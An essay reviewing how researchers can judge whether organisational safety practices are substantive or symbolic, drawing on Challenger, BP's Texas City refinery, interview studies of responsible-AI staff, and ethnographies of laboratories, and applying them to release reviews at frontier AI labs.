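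*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a cycle that began in the 1970s, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. When engineers found a sign of danger in the joints, they formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, made a repair or an argument for safety, and officially accepted the remaining risk. After the shuttle flew and came back, they judged the next sign of danger against what they had last accepted rather than the original standard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty that engineers added as an extra seal. Because the shuttle kept returning, the repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

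Small increases in risk can compound. Suppose a company approves each new product if it is no more than 10 per cent riskier than the last. After ten rounds, it could approve a product about two and a half times as risky as the original. An auditor who checked any one of the ten decisions would still find that the company had followed its rule.

The NASA case does not fit a simple contrast between substantive and symbolic practices. The reviews were substantive, since engineers examined the joints, changed the design and had to justify each flight, and much of this work would not have happened without the reviews. The case is not policy–practice decoupling, because people followed the policy. Means–ends decoupling is closer, but NASA's reviews were connected to safety at first and lost that connection gradually, through decisions that each looked reasonable to the people who made them. Researchers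 who asked only whether staff followed the rules and whether the reviews ever changed anything would have answered yes to both and missed the danger.

Before Thiokol withdrew its objection to the launch, one senior manager told another to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. To many readers this sounds like the pressure Vaughan had set aside in her interpretation. She answers that NASA's culture demanded numerical evidence for any claim about safety, and the engineers did not have enough to show that the cold was dangerous. Both accounts may be partly right, since pressure to keep flying could have shaped what NASA counted as adequate evidence long before the night before the launch. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book by the federal health research agency AHRQ, lists two causes besides the schedule: knowledge divided among separate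 parts of the organisation, and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results.

In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. NASA had seen such foam strikes on earlier flights and come to accept them, which strengthens Vaughan's account. But researchers studied both shuttles, like Clarke's oil spills, because they ended in disaster. Other engineering teams have presumably accepted a series of small anomalies and been right to do so.

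### What BP counted

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The federal Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review, and BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The panel's job was to examine how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries, not to establish the cause of the explosion. It published its report in January 2007.

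The panel surveyed the workforce, interviewed people from the refineries up to senior management, read company documents and sent technical consultants to inspect the sites, which let it check each source against the others. For example, workers might complain about a refinery whose equipment was in good order, or managers might describe a maintenance programme that the consultants could not find in operation.

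The panel's best-known finding is that BP wrongly took its improved injury rates as a sign that process safety was also acceptable. Process safety is about preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can destroy a plant. BP had worked hard on personal safety, which is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents. These hurt one or a few people at a time and happen often enough to count, but their rate can fall while a plant's pressure equipment deteriorates.

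The company also had safety audits, but the panel thought they mainly checked that the required management systems were in place. BP did not use them to find out whether those systems made its plants safe. Michael Power had described this kind of auditing in general terms ten years earlier.

The survey found that managers at most of the refineries had a better opinion of process safety than the operators and maintenance workers who handled the equipment, a difference that an audit of documents would have missed. Interviewing only managers would have given too favourable a picture. The refineries also differed from one another, although they all belonged to the same company. The panel found an open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington State, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting.

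BP commissioned and paid for the review only after a disaster had made one hard to avoid. The panel had no refineries owned by other companies to compare with BP's, so it could not say whether BP was worse than its rivals. The survey measured workers' opinions of safety, which may be harsher just after an explosion at their refinery than they would have been a year before. The site inspections matter because corrosion in pipes can be checked without relying on those opinions. The panel also had unusual access, since few companies let outsiders question their workforce and inspect their equipment, even for a review they have commissioned.

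### From chemical plants to AI labs

Some of these methods would work at an AI lab with little change. Researchers could survey engineers and executives separately, as the Baker Panel did, and compare how they describe the same release review. Following Vaughan, they could trace one release criterion across several models to see whether it changed. They could also ask who is responsible for a commitment and what that person can decide. Kalev and colleagues found that assigning responsibility mattered, but the employers they studied could count the managers they had promoted each year. A safety officer at a lab has no such count, so assigning responsibility may be less effective there.

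Statistical comparison is much harder with so few frontier labs. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, while METR found twelve AI companies with a frontier safety policy. Suppose six of the twelve give their review board a veto, and five of those six improve on some measure of safety, compared with one of the other six. Even if the veto had no effect and the six improving companies fell into the two groups by chance, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 8 times in 100. The companies also differ in size, products and legal position, and twelve cases are too few to adjust for all of those differences.

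A comparison also needs companies without the practice, but California now requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework. Researchers can compare what the frameworks contain, but they can no longer compare large developers that have one with large developers that don't. They can still compare a lab's rules for hacking with its rules for biological weapons, or compare the lab before and after it changed a rule. The five BP refineries are a useful model for comparisons within a company because they differed even though BP owned them all.

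Nuclear power is closer to AI in having few companies. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear operators' own safety institute, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful. Regulation limited competition between the institute's members, and a federal regulator backed the institute. Twice the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. AI labs compete fiercely, and no US regulator has an established practice of shutting down a model because of an industry body's assessment.

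The lack of an outcome measure is a more serious obstacle than the small number of labs. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because Congress had already required factories to report their emissions, for unrelated reasons. They warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". Even in chemicals they left out accidents, which were too rare for them to learn much about any one company. AI labs have no equivalent of the emissions register, and there is no agreement on what one should contain.

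Researchers could measure earlier steps in the chain between a safety practice and a disaster, such as how long a lab takes to repair a known weakness, how often outside testers get past its safeguards, or whether a bad test result ever changed a launch date. These measures would provide some evidence of whether a practice is substantive, but none would show by itself that catastrophe had become less likely. BP's injury rates illustrate the risk of measuring what is easy to count instead of what matters. A lab might get steadily better at stopping its chatbot from insulting people while its protection against the theft of a dangerous model stayed weak.

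The worst harms described in the labs' policies have not happened, so there is no record to check forecasts against. The chemical industry had Bhopal, and refineries had earlier explosions. A run of AI releases without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and the 24 safe returns before it were compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 12 per cent per flight. NASA at least had damaged O-rings to examine after some of those flights, but it took them as proof that the joints could tolerate damage.

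AI labs will also have warning signs short of a disaster, such as a safeguard that fails in testing or a model that behaves unexpectedly. Researchers can already study how labs respond to them. Because labs revise their policies, researchers should keep the old versions and compare each release with the lab's original standard and with the previous release.

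## What have interview studies inside AI companies found?

Researchers have mostly had to learn how AI companies respond to warning signs by asking the people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies mostly concern responsible AI (RAI) work, such as checking whether a model treats men and women equally, rather than tests for catastrophic abilities. But they still show what tends to happen when a company hires someone to raise problems with a product that other people want to release.

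### Mostly interviews, mostly in the West

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore have many accounts of how reviews went, but they have rarely watched one, so they can rarely compare what people say with what they do.

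The participants came mainly from Western countries. Deng and colleagues report 130 studies with American participants in one passage and an American share of 38 per cent in another. These figures are inconsistent, but the United States ranks first on both. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia, so the review is weak evidence about Chinese developers.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI products, and all nine had previously published studies that met the review's criteria. They know the field well, but they are assessing their own work and, in most cases, their employer's industry. Their conclusions are still unfavourable to that industry, with more than 120 of the 161 studies reporting that companies give responsible AI (RAI) work a lower priority than other AI development.

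That figure is a count of papers, so it does not show how many companies neglect the work. Researchers often promise to keep employers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many of the papers describe the same few large companies. Many participants also do RAI work themselves and have their own reasons to say it needs more support.

### Persuading one team at a time

When Ali and colleagues began their fieldwork in 2022, many technology companies had already published AI principles and hired people to apply them. The researchers approached more than 150 professionals, partly through LinkedIn and referrals, and interviewed 25. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on responsible AI, at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The introduction also mentions observing industry workshops and training, but the methods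 section describes about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars, so the researchers did not watch any internal reviews. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

The interviewees said that product teams were usually friendly, but difficulties arose when a recommendation would delay a launch. Ethics workers who found a problem generally could not order a change, so they had to persuade the product manager, who controlled the team's time and resources. The product manager had a launch date that senior leaders had set, and targets for revenue or user numbers, and spending a month relabelling a biased dataset would help with none of these.

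Ethics workers therefore spent much of their effort on personal relationships. One interviewee tried to find out who had the most influence in a team before presenting results to it. Another picked up the team's jargon, avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness", and offered to help build a better product. Changes had a chance when a team was interested, but some ethics workers gave up on indifferent teams and turned to friendlier ones. Frequent reorganisations then broke up these relationships. One intern had three different bosses during three months at a company.

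This made the results inconsistent. A company could correct a bias in one product and release another with the same bias because a different manager ran the second team. Whether a researcher judged the company's practices symbolic or substantive would then depend on which team they asked about.

Product teams also wanted numbers that ethics workers could not supply. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit, a set of software tests for unequal treatment, asked what score they had to reach, but often neither the law nor research set one. The intern's job was to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring harmful activity on its platform than by slowing it down. He did not remember seeing any evidence that strong while he worked there. Without it, the company continued to favour features that increased activity.

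People who kept pressing their concerns took a personal risk. Their employers judged them on product targets, so delaying a product could harm their careers. One man had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

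The same risk affects the evidence. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who agreed refused to be recorded. People who had seen the most serious disputes may have been the least free to talk, but those who had left in frustration may have been more willing, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction.

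Ali and colleagues heard from people outside the ethics teams. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up. However, academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew personally at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to support a general claim, but the question was useful because a product manager who has never heard of the ethics team is unlikely to have changed a product on its advice.

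### Measuring a harm and fixing it

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. They conducted the interviews between February and July 2023 and recruited participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and referrals. All 26 were in the United States, and 18 worked for companies with at least 80,000 employees. The researchers left out legal and policy teams because they wanted people who dealt directly with products.

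Ahlawat and colleagues distinguished between whether ethics staff had made their methods part of company routine and whether that routine changed any products. They found real progress in making the methods routine. Some teams had built tests for unfair or toxic output into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product. At some companies, release reviews were voluntary at first, and ethics staff had to chase product teams to do them, but the reviews became compulsory once leaders supported them.

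Progress on the second question was much weaker. Ethics staff had far more control over measuring harms than over fixing them. Measuring a harm requires little from the product team, but fixing it can delay a launch or remove a feature that the company wants to sell. One participant, whose team had put a fairness measure into the company's testing software, said that getting people to act on it was harder.

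The clearest case came from a scientist whose team was helping to reduce the harms of a major new product. They had three months before release, and the message they received was "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Someone who checked only whether it had a review and whether staff carried it out would have missed that the team had little power to change the launch.

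In another case, ethics staff wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Researchers would do better to describe each of these decisions separately than to label the whole review substantive or symbolic.

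The compulsory reviews also had some effect. Product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results, and some senior leaders read them closely enough to question whether a team had selected flattering data. Reviewers could require essential changes before release, but they often left fixes that would take longer for a later version. Several participants who worked on generative AI said that staff had already known about some of the problems that dominated the news after a release, but that fixing them had not been a priority.

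Of the arguments participants described for persuading a product team, legal risk was the most effective. One participant recommended using the company's lawyers as arbitrators, because a lawyer who says that regulation requires a change can override an unwilling executive. Others presented an ethical problem as a product defect. A public scandal, or the fear of one during an election, also temporarily gave ethics staff more power, and some turned an emergency repair into a lasting project.

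Each argument also limited what staff could achieve. A manager who worked on fairness said it was almost impossible to get work approved if it addressed no near-term legal risk and would clearly harm the product's results. Some teams had moved from making models easier to understand to preparing for regulation. The study's title borrows from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release, because Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that companies had a similarly minimal kind of ethics.

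The participants often admitted that they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. They could report that they had submitted a finding and whether the product had changed, but they were less able to say whether the finding was the reason. Calling a practice substantive requires that judgment, so the study is stronger evidence about what ethics staff did than about why a company released a product.

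### What founders told investors

Start-ups showed a different gap between how they described their work and how they did it. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American companies, seven of them in healthcare. They recruited through online groups, direct messages and professional contacts. Many of the entrepreneurs considered "AI" a vague marketing word but used it because investors and clients expected it. They said that inside the company they chose data carefully and tested their models rigorously.

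One entrepreneur said that customers and investors wanted to see an accuracy of at least 90 per cent, whatever the figure measured. If a model fell short on "top 3" accuracy, which counts the model as correct if the right answer is among its three best guesses, his company could report "top 5" accuracy instead. The same model would score higher on that measure. Another entrepreneur had used more varied data so that his product would work for more people. This lowered his accuracy figures and made his product look worse than those of competitors who had used easier data.

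Decoupling usually means that a company's conduct is worse than its official account, but these entrepreneurs described internal work that was more careful than their advertising. A researcher who knew only the advertising could have underestimated that work, and one who compared accuracy figures could have preferred the less careful company. The evidence for the careful work is weaker than the evidence for the exaggeration, because the entrepreneurs had strong reason to describe their own science as rigorous and little reason to invent stories about misleading investors.

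Winecoff and Watkins also asked about regulation. Most of the entrepreneurs supported privacy rules, and some protected users' data before any law required it. Several of those who discussed the American approval process for medical devices found it burdensome, and some looked for loopholes. Winecoff and Watkins suggest that companies adopt rules more fully when they already agree with them. A simpler explanation they give is that medical approval takes more money and expertise than privacy compliance. The study was exploratory and its sample small, and they say its results do not generalise to AI start-ups as a whole.

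### The managers who were supposed to decide

Ethics staff often said that product managers held the power. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, just over half of them American. A large Californian technology company sent the interview invitation to its employees and partners, assuring them that it would not see their answers. The researchers found other interviewees by email and referral, and recruited the survey respondents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

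The product managers saw themselves as guardrails, who uphold standards that senior leaders have set, rather than as gatekeepers, who could decide on ethical grounds whether a product went out. They could do some things on their own, such as reviewing their team's work or protecting personal data, but they needed support from their superiors for an audit, an adversarial test or a delayed launch.

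At least two explanations would reconcile this with what ethics staff said. Product managers may control the schedule day to day while executives fix the launch date, in which case both groups described their own part of the process accurately. Or each group may have assigned the responsibility to someone else. Smith and colleagues found that managers were held back by uncertainty about what responsible AI required and by a sense that responsibility was spread among many people. A researcher would need to interview the ethics worker, the product manager and the executive involved in a particular launch to find out who could have stopped it.

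In the survey, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the organisation had principles. The researchers used logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than probabilities. If the fourteen is a ratio of odds, and 10 per cent of managers without such support reported a practice, then about 61 per cent of those with it would do so, or roughly six times as many.

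Even so, the figure shows an association between survey answers. Managers who like working for a company may describe both its leaders and its practices favourably, and running audits may itself make a company's leaders seem committed. The survey was also open to managers who only used generative AI tools in their everyday work, so it covers many people who do not build AI models. It supports the ethics workers' complaint that little happens without senior backing, with evidence from people in a different job.

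### More structure, less change in authority

Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues did their fieldwork several years ago, and companies have since built more formal arrangements. In the studies from before about 2022 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, RAI work depended largely on individual volunteers. Developers discovered biases by chance or discussed them informally, and many had never tested for fairness. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found specialised jobs, regular testing procedures, internal audits and oversight committees. Some companies had added the quality of documentation to employees' performance targets.

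Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people at different companies in different years. RAI specialists are easier to find now that the job exists, so later samples may include more people from well-organised teams. A study by Emmanuelle Vaast, which Deng and colleagues cite, partly avoids this problem. She interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But this is their impression of the change, and companies can take ethics more seriously without changing their launch dates.

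In the recent studies, RAI teams still describe having too few staff and too little time, and some say that tight deadlines limit them to superficial tests. Leaders still resist work that would cost money or delay a launch. Deng and colleagues also discuss proposals for algorithm review boards, which would examine high-stakes decisions about AI systems. These boards are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, enough resources or a place in the development process.

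More than 120 of the reviewed studies found that people doing responsible AI work lacked relevant expertise or training. In one of them, from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. This is means–ends decoupling, and wider use of toolkits could make it more common unless training also improves.

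Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles, committees and documents can become symbolic compliance if they do not affect product decisions, and think this may already be happening. They draw a parallel with Lauren Edelman's research on how employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Their evidence is largely practitioners' own fears that their work is becoming a box-ticking exercise. Those fears are a reason to investigate, but worried employees may underestimate the effect of a review that makes engineers more careful before they submit anything.

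### From fairness teams to frontier labs

None of these studies shows how a frontier lab decides whether to release a model that can help build a weapon. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies that mostly concern older kinds of machine learning, and they say it is unclear whether the findings apply to the development of large general-purpose models. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as subjects for future research. Ahlawat and colleagues finished their interviews in July 2023, two months before the first frontier safety policy appeared, so their participants could not have described one in operation.

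The boundary between the two fields is somewhat blurred. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees worked on generative AI at very large companies, and a few of those companies may since have published frontier safety policies. Nobody outside the research team can check this because the employers are anonymous.

A safety team at a frontier lab may be in a stronger position than a fairness team was. Most frontier safety policies set conditions for halting a release, while the engineers in Ali and colleagues' study often had no agreed threshold for fairness. The lab's leaders may also worry more about catastrophe than the leaders of a social media company worried about bias. California's Senate Bill 53 gives safety staff at large developers a legal argument, the kind Ahlawat and colleagues found most effective. But staff can invoke only what the lab has chosen to promise in its own framework.

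The argument from product quality probably transfers less well. A speech recogniser that works for more accents is fairer and also sells better, so the ethics worker and the product manager can want the same thing. With dangerous capabilities, safety and sales can conflict. A model that is better at finding security flaws is more useful both to the programmers who pay for it and to criminals. Safety staff could still present some safeguards as product improvements, since business customers do not want a model that strangers can easily manipulate. But safety staff would struggle to present a six-month delay that way.

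The percentages and counts therefore do not carry over. More than 120 of 161 papers found RAI work neglected, but this does not make it 75 per cent likely that a particular lab's release review is powerless. The process that the interviewees described can carry over as a hypothesis, because it does not depend on the work being about fairness. It requires a group that looks for problems, another group that controls the launch, and no rule that obliges the second to act on what the first finds. A frontier lab might meet all three conditions, or it might have given its safety staff a veto, in which case the third would not hold.

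An interviewer could test this by asking about one recent release in detail. When did the safety team first get the model, and was it the version that customers later received? At one of the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied, the product team had not given ethics staff access to a version that matched the public product, so the ethics staff had to write their own software to collect its outputs. Had executives already chosen the launch date when the test results arrived? What happened to the finding that the launch team liked least? The answers are more useful than a general opinion about whether the company takes safety seriously, and the interviewer can ask the people who wanted to launch the same questions.

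Researchers may find it harder to recruit interviewees at frontier labs than they did at large technology companies. Ali and colleagues could conceal an interviewee among a company's tens of thousands of employees. If only a handful of people at a lab test whether models can help make biological weapons, their employer may be able to identify anyone who describes a dispute over one of those tests from the story alone.

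## What can an observer inside a lab see, and what does access cost?

An ethnographer who is in the room when a safety team and a product team disagree can record the argument without relying on either side to describe it later. But ethnography is slow, and attending a lab's meetings requires the lab's permission, which gives the lab some influence over the research.

### In the meeting and afterwards

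An observer at a release review can note who speaks, which results nobody asks about, and whether anyone discusses a delay as a real possibility. Interviewees rarely mention a question that nobody raised, and they remember the same meeting differently. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson interviewed ten people, including the Secretary of Energy, who had attended a two-day meeting in May 1993 about whether the United States needed further nuclear tests. *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, his article for the Institute for Advanced Study, reports that all ten agreed the meeting had gone badly for the directors of the weapons laboratories, but that their accounts differed in other respects. An observer can misunderstand a meeting too, but notes written the same day don't depend on old memories or on how the decision turned out.

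Observers can also compare what people say in a meeting with what they write afterwards. Suppose a tester tells the review board that she ran out of time before trying the strongest attack on a model's safeguards. The minutes record that testing found no successful attack, and the system card repeats the sentence. The sentence is true, and an interviewer who had read the card would have no reason to ask about an attack that nobody tried. An observer with notes from the meeting could look through the drafts to find out who removed the tester's warning and when. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a colleague having run the attack the following week, so the observer has to keep following the matter.

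A researcher who attends only the meetings could still mistake a ceremonial meeting for one that makes a decision, because the participants may have settled everything the day before. Following one problem from its discovery to its resolution reduces this risk, because the researcher also sees how people handle it outside the meetings.

### What can go down the drain?

Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, followed problems in this way at an American research university they call Eastern University. Its more than 500 laboratories used radioactive, biological and chemical materials. In 1999 federal environmental inspectors spent five days there and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both sides regarded all but one as minor, and the university had never had a spill or a radioactive leak. The inspectors' main complaint was that they could not tell who was responsible for what.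 Some laboratories had no accidents but could not show how they avoided them. To settle the case, the university promised to create a management system for environment, health and safety.

It then hired coordinators to inspect the laboratories and persuade scientists to correct problems. One item on the coordinators' checklist was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", but neither phrase was defined. The specialists who had long advised the laboratories had seen many university-wide initiatives come and go, and they gave the coordinators little help. One had learned to "ignore it until it goes away".

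From 2001 to 2007, a team of ethnographers observed the new system. Some sat in on the committees designing it, while others worked in laboratories and waited for the committees' decisions to arrive. The team met every week to compare notes. Huising and Silbey identified more than 30 questions about compliance and recorded how scientists, specialists and coordinators each described the problem and resolved it. They don't explain how the university came to admit the observers. The university had already promised to publicise its new system, which may have made it more willing to accept researchers.

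One of the questions was what scientists could pour down a laboratory sink. Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified the waste, a belief one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement". The coordinators asked scientists, specialists, maintenance staff and even a spouse, and studied the building plans. They learned that one old building had once had a treatment facility, and that buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips to treat wastewater. Later renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who moved to buildings without treatment had kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues. The coordinators eventually got the university to put a sticker above laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory.

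Scientists interviewed about waste would often have given sincere but mistaken answers. The specialists knew about the drains but gave advice case by case, without explaining it. Senior managers noticed that some coordinators did excellent work, but attributed this to individual talent and did not see that the coordinators had worked out the rules together. No single informant could have told a researcher the whole story, but the ethnographers could reconstruct it because they were there while the coordinators worked it out.

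The coordinators aimed for practices close to the regulations and accepted that these would never match them perfectly. A strict reader would have found a gap between rule and practice throughout the study. But the coordinators were changing what people did every day, and in the seventh year the federal inspectors returned, declared the university compliant and lifted the settlement. Huising and Silbey report no measurements of the wastewater, so this is better evidence about conduct than about pollution. Safety staff at an AI lab who depart from the written policy may likewise be evading it or making it workable, so a researcher has to find out what they do instead.

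Huising and Silbey thought the coordinators succeeded partly because much of their time was unscheduled, nobody supervised them closely, and outside inspectors would return. Staff who have to test one model after another before fixed launch dates may not have that unscheduled time.

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

An observer can see which checks a team drops as a deadline approaches, a detail that an interviewee may have forgotten months later. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week ethnography of three developers at a private American university who were building a chatbot to give instructors advice on teaching. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a type of AI system that produces text. From June to August 2025, the first author attended the team's daily meetings and read its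 email, shared documents and Slack messages, for a total of 70.8 hours of observation, or about six hours a week. The researcher also interviewed the developers and the teaching experts who advised them.

The developers first hoped to record real consultations between instructors and experts, but gave this up because recording could damage the trust between them. They then staged conversations with four participants, which produced too little usable material. Next they had 18 experts exchange messages with a simulated instructor, which produced more than 130 dialogues. These were still too few to train the model, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in a similar style. They did not have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly, and assessed only what the model produced after training on them.

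The developers also relied less on experts for evaluation as the project went on. Experts helped write the criteria and at first rated the chatbot's answers, but rating proved too tedious, so the developers took it over. A language model also scored answers. When the experts disagreed with its scores, they adjusted the wording of the criteria. They could not immediately test whether a change had helped, so they made only minor edits.

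A truthful public summary of the project could have included the experts' work supplying example dialogues, shaping the criteria and rating answers, but left out that the developers had turned to synthetic dialogues for training and had not checked them first. A good interviewer might have learned about the unchecked dialogues, and Szymanski and colleagues rely on interviews for many of the developers' reasons. By observing the team, the researcher could also see the order of events and the options the developers rejected.

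The study suggests that in the last weeks before a launch, a researcher with similar access to a frontier lab could watch which check the team drops first, who agrees to drop it, and whether the system card mentions the missing check. But a teaching chatbot is very different from a frontier model, so the study is not evidence that a frontier lab would skip a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Studying a laboratory with secrets

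Gusterson worked under tighter restrictions. He studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and described it in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had been an anti-nuclear activist and became curious about weapons scientists after debating one at a high school and liking him.

Gusterson's first contact at the laboratory was the father of a student in his department at Stanford University, as he recalled in an interview with Dreifus (2002), *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*. Gusterson drove to Livermore to ask whether the research was feasible. The father, a weapons designer, told his life story for three hours and then led him to other people at the laboratory. Gusterson asked each interviewee to suggest more. He moved to Livermore in 1987 and over two years lived in three houses with people who worked at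 the laboratory. He also attended several churches and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams, as he told Helen Caldicott, an anti-nuclear campaigner. He ate in the laboratory's cafeteria, and always identified himself and explained what he was doing. He eventually recorded more than 100 interviews, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*.

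None of this gave him access to classified work, which the scientists could not discuss even with their wives. But he could study how secrecy affected the scientists. In a passage from *Nuclear Rites* that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, he writes that the laboratory applied its secrecy rules unevenly and that scientists differed widely in how they interpreted them. Even so, the rules isolated the scientists as a privileged group, encouraged loyalty and exposed them to vague surveillance that they could internalise. Someone who had only read the rules would not have known how unevenly the laboratory applied them.

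Gusterson had expected the weapons scientists to be conservatives who feared communism, but many were liberals, including some who had protested against the Vietnam War. One scientist thought designing nuclear weapons was more moral than designing conventional ones because he was convinced that nobody would use the nuclear ones. The designers cared intensely about nuclear tests, which showed them whether they had understood the physics. Gusterson told Dreifus that the tests also helped convince the scientists that they controlled the weapons. Capability tests at an AI lab might similarly give staff both information about a model and a feeling of control that the information does not justify.

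He had known the laboratory for years, so he could compare what people said at different times. In the late 1980s the laboratory insisted that it could not be sure of its weapons without testing them. Within a decade, after testing had ended and the government had promised the laboratories generous funding for other research, its staff had come to agree that they could do without tests. In 1995 a senior designer told him that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of their own good judgement. On a later visit, designers told him that they had great confidence in the weapons, and he noticed a banner announcing that the new programme was working. A researcher who had made only that visit might not have learned of the earlier doubts.

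Gusterson did not claim to know whether the weapons would work, and doubted his standing to question the physicists' judgement. An ethnographer who could not see a frontier lab's test results would be in a similar position. By living among the staff, the ethnographer could learn how they came to believe a model was safe, but not whether the results supported that belief.

### Bargaining with the lab

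Gusterson made his contacts through individual scientists and the life of the town, so he did not depend on managers to choose them. But a researcher who wants to attend release reviews has to negotiate with the lab. *Critical Ethnography in National Security Institutions* (Wright, 2022) describes some of the same obstacles at institutions that handle classified information and are hard to enter.

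The lab will probably ask for confidentiality, and it has good reason to protect some details, such as how a model could help someone make a weapon. But a broad agreement could also prevent the researcher from reporting that executives had overruled the safety team. Ethnographers often use false names to protect the people they study, but there are so few frontier labs that readers might still recognise one unless the researcher also left out the model, the date and the danger under discussion. Without those details, nobody could compare the account with the lab's published policy.

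The lab may also ask to review the manuscript before publication. A reasonable agreement would let the lab correct errors and remove specified kinds of secret within a fixed number of weeks, and let the researcher report how many passages the lab removed. Even then, a researcher who hopes to return might soften a criticism before the lab sees it. Gusterson invited subjects of *Nuclear Rites* to respond in the book itself. It ends with 14 pages of comments by nine of them, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and anti-nuclear activists, according to Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* (1998). Readers can therefore compare his account with their objections.

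Given the choice, a lab is likely to offer access to a team that it is proud of. This bias can be useful if the researcher allows for it. Huising and Silbey deliberately chose Eastern, an organisation with committed leaders and ample resources. It still struggled to put its rules into practice, so carelessness or lack of money cannot fully explain such struggles. If Eastern had succeeded easily, the study would have provided little evidence about less committed organisations. Similarly, a powerless review in a lab's showcase team would be stronger evidence about its other teams than an effective one.

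A researcher can ask to select teams at random or to follow a problem from one team to another, although a lab may have ordinary reasons to refuse. Watching only the safety team would be a mistake. Gray and Silbey's *Governing Inside the Organization* uses ethnographic data from several sites to study how people with different positions, expertise and autonomy interpret regulation.

### How observers change what they see

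People may behave better when someone is watching. For example, a review board might ask harder questions with a researcher at the table. A long stay helps because staff preparing a launch cannot easily keep up a performance for months. One specialist at Eastern laughed and said "we just need to duck" until the new system went away, which does not sound like someone trying to impress an observer. But people do not forget that a researcher is studying them. When Gusterson gave a talk on his research, a hydrogen bomb designer came in a loincloth and shook a goat's head with a rattle inside it every time he made a point. Gusterson took this as satire of an anthropologist who treated scientists as primitives.

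An observer's presence can also make a practice more substantive for a while. The coordinators at Eastern worked as they did partly because they expected inspectors to return. Similarly, a review board that expects a researcher every Tuesday might start to read the test results more carefully. The researcher would then see a real improvement but could overestimate how well the board works without an observer. Records from before the researcher arrived, such as how often the board asked for more tests, provide a partial check.

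The observer may change as well. Gusterson arrived in Livermore afraid of nuclear weapons and had bad dreams about nuclear war. Over time he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb, and the dreams stopped. He told Dreifus that an anthropologist who is not changed by fieldwork has not done it properly. That may be true for someone who wants to understand weapons scientists, but such a change is more troubling in a researcher or embedded evaluator who has to judge whether a lab takes a danger seriously enough. Spending a year among people who are calm about a risk can make anyone calmer without any new evidence.

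Readers can also confuse an observer's views with those of the people observed. *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, an MIT News article, reported that Gusterson now viewed weapons work as "important and honorable". But in the passage it quotes from his book, those words describe what the scientist he had debated believed.

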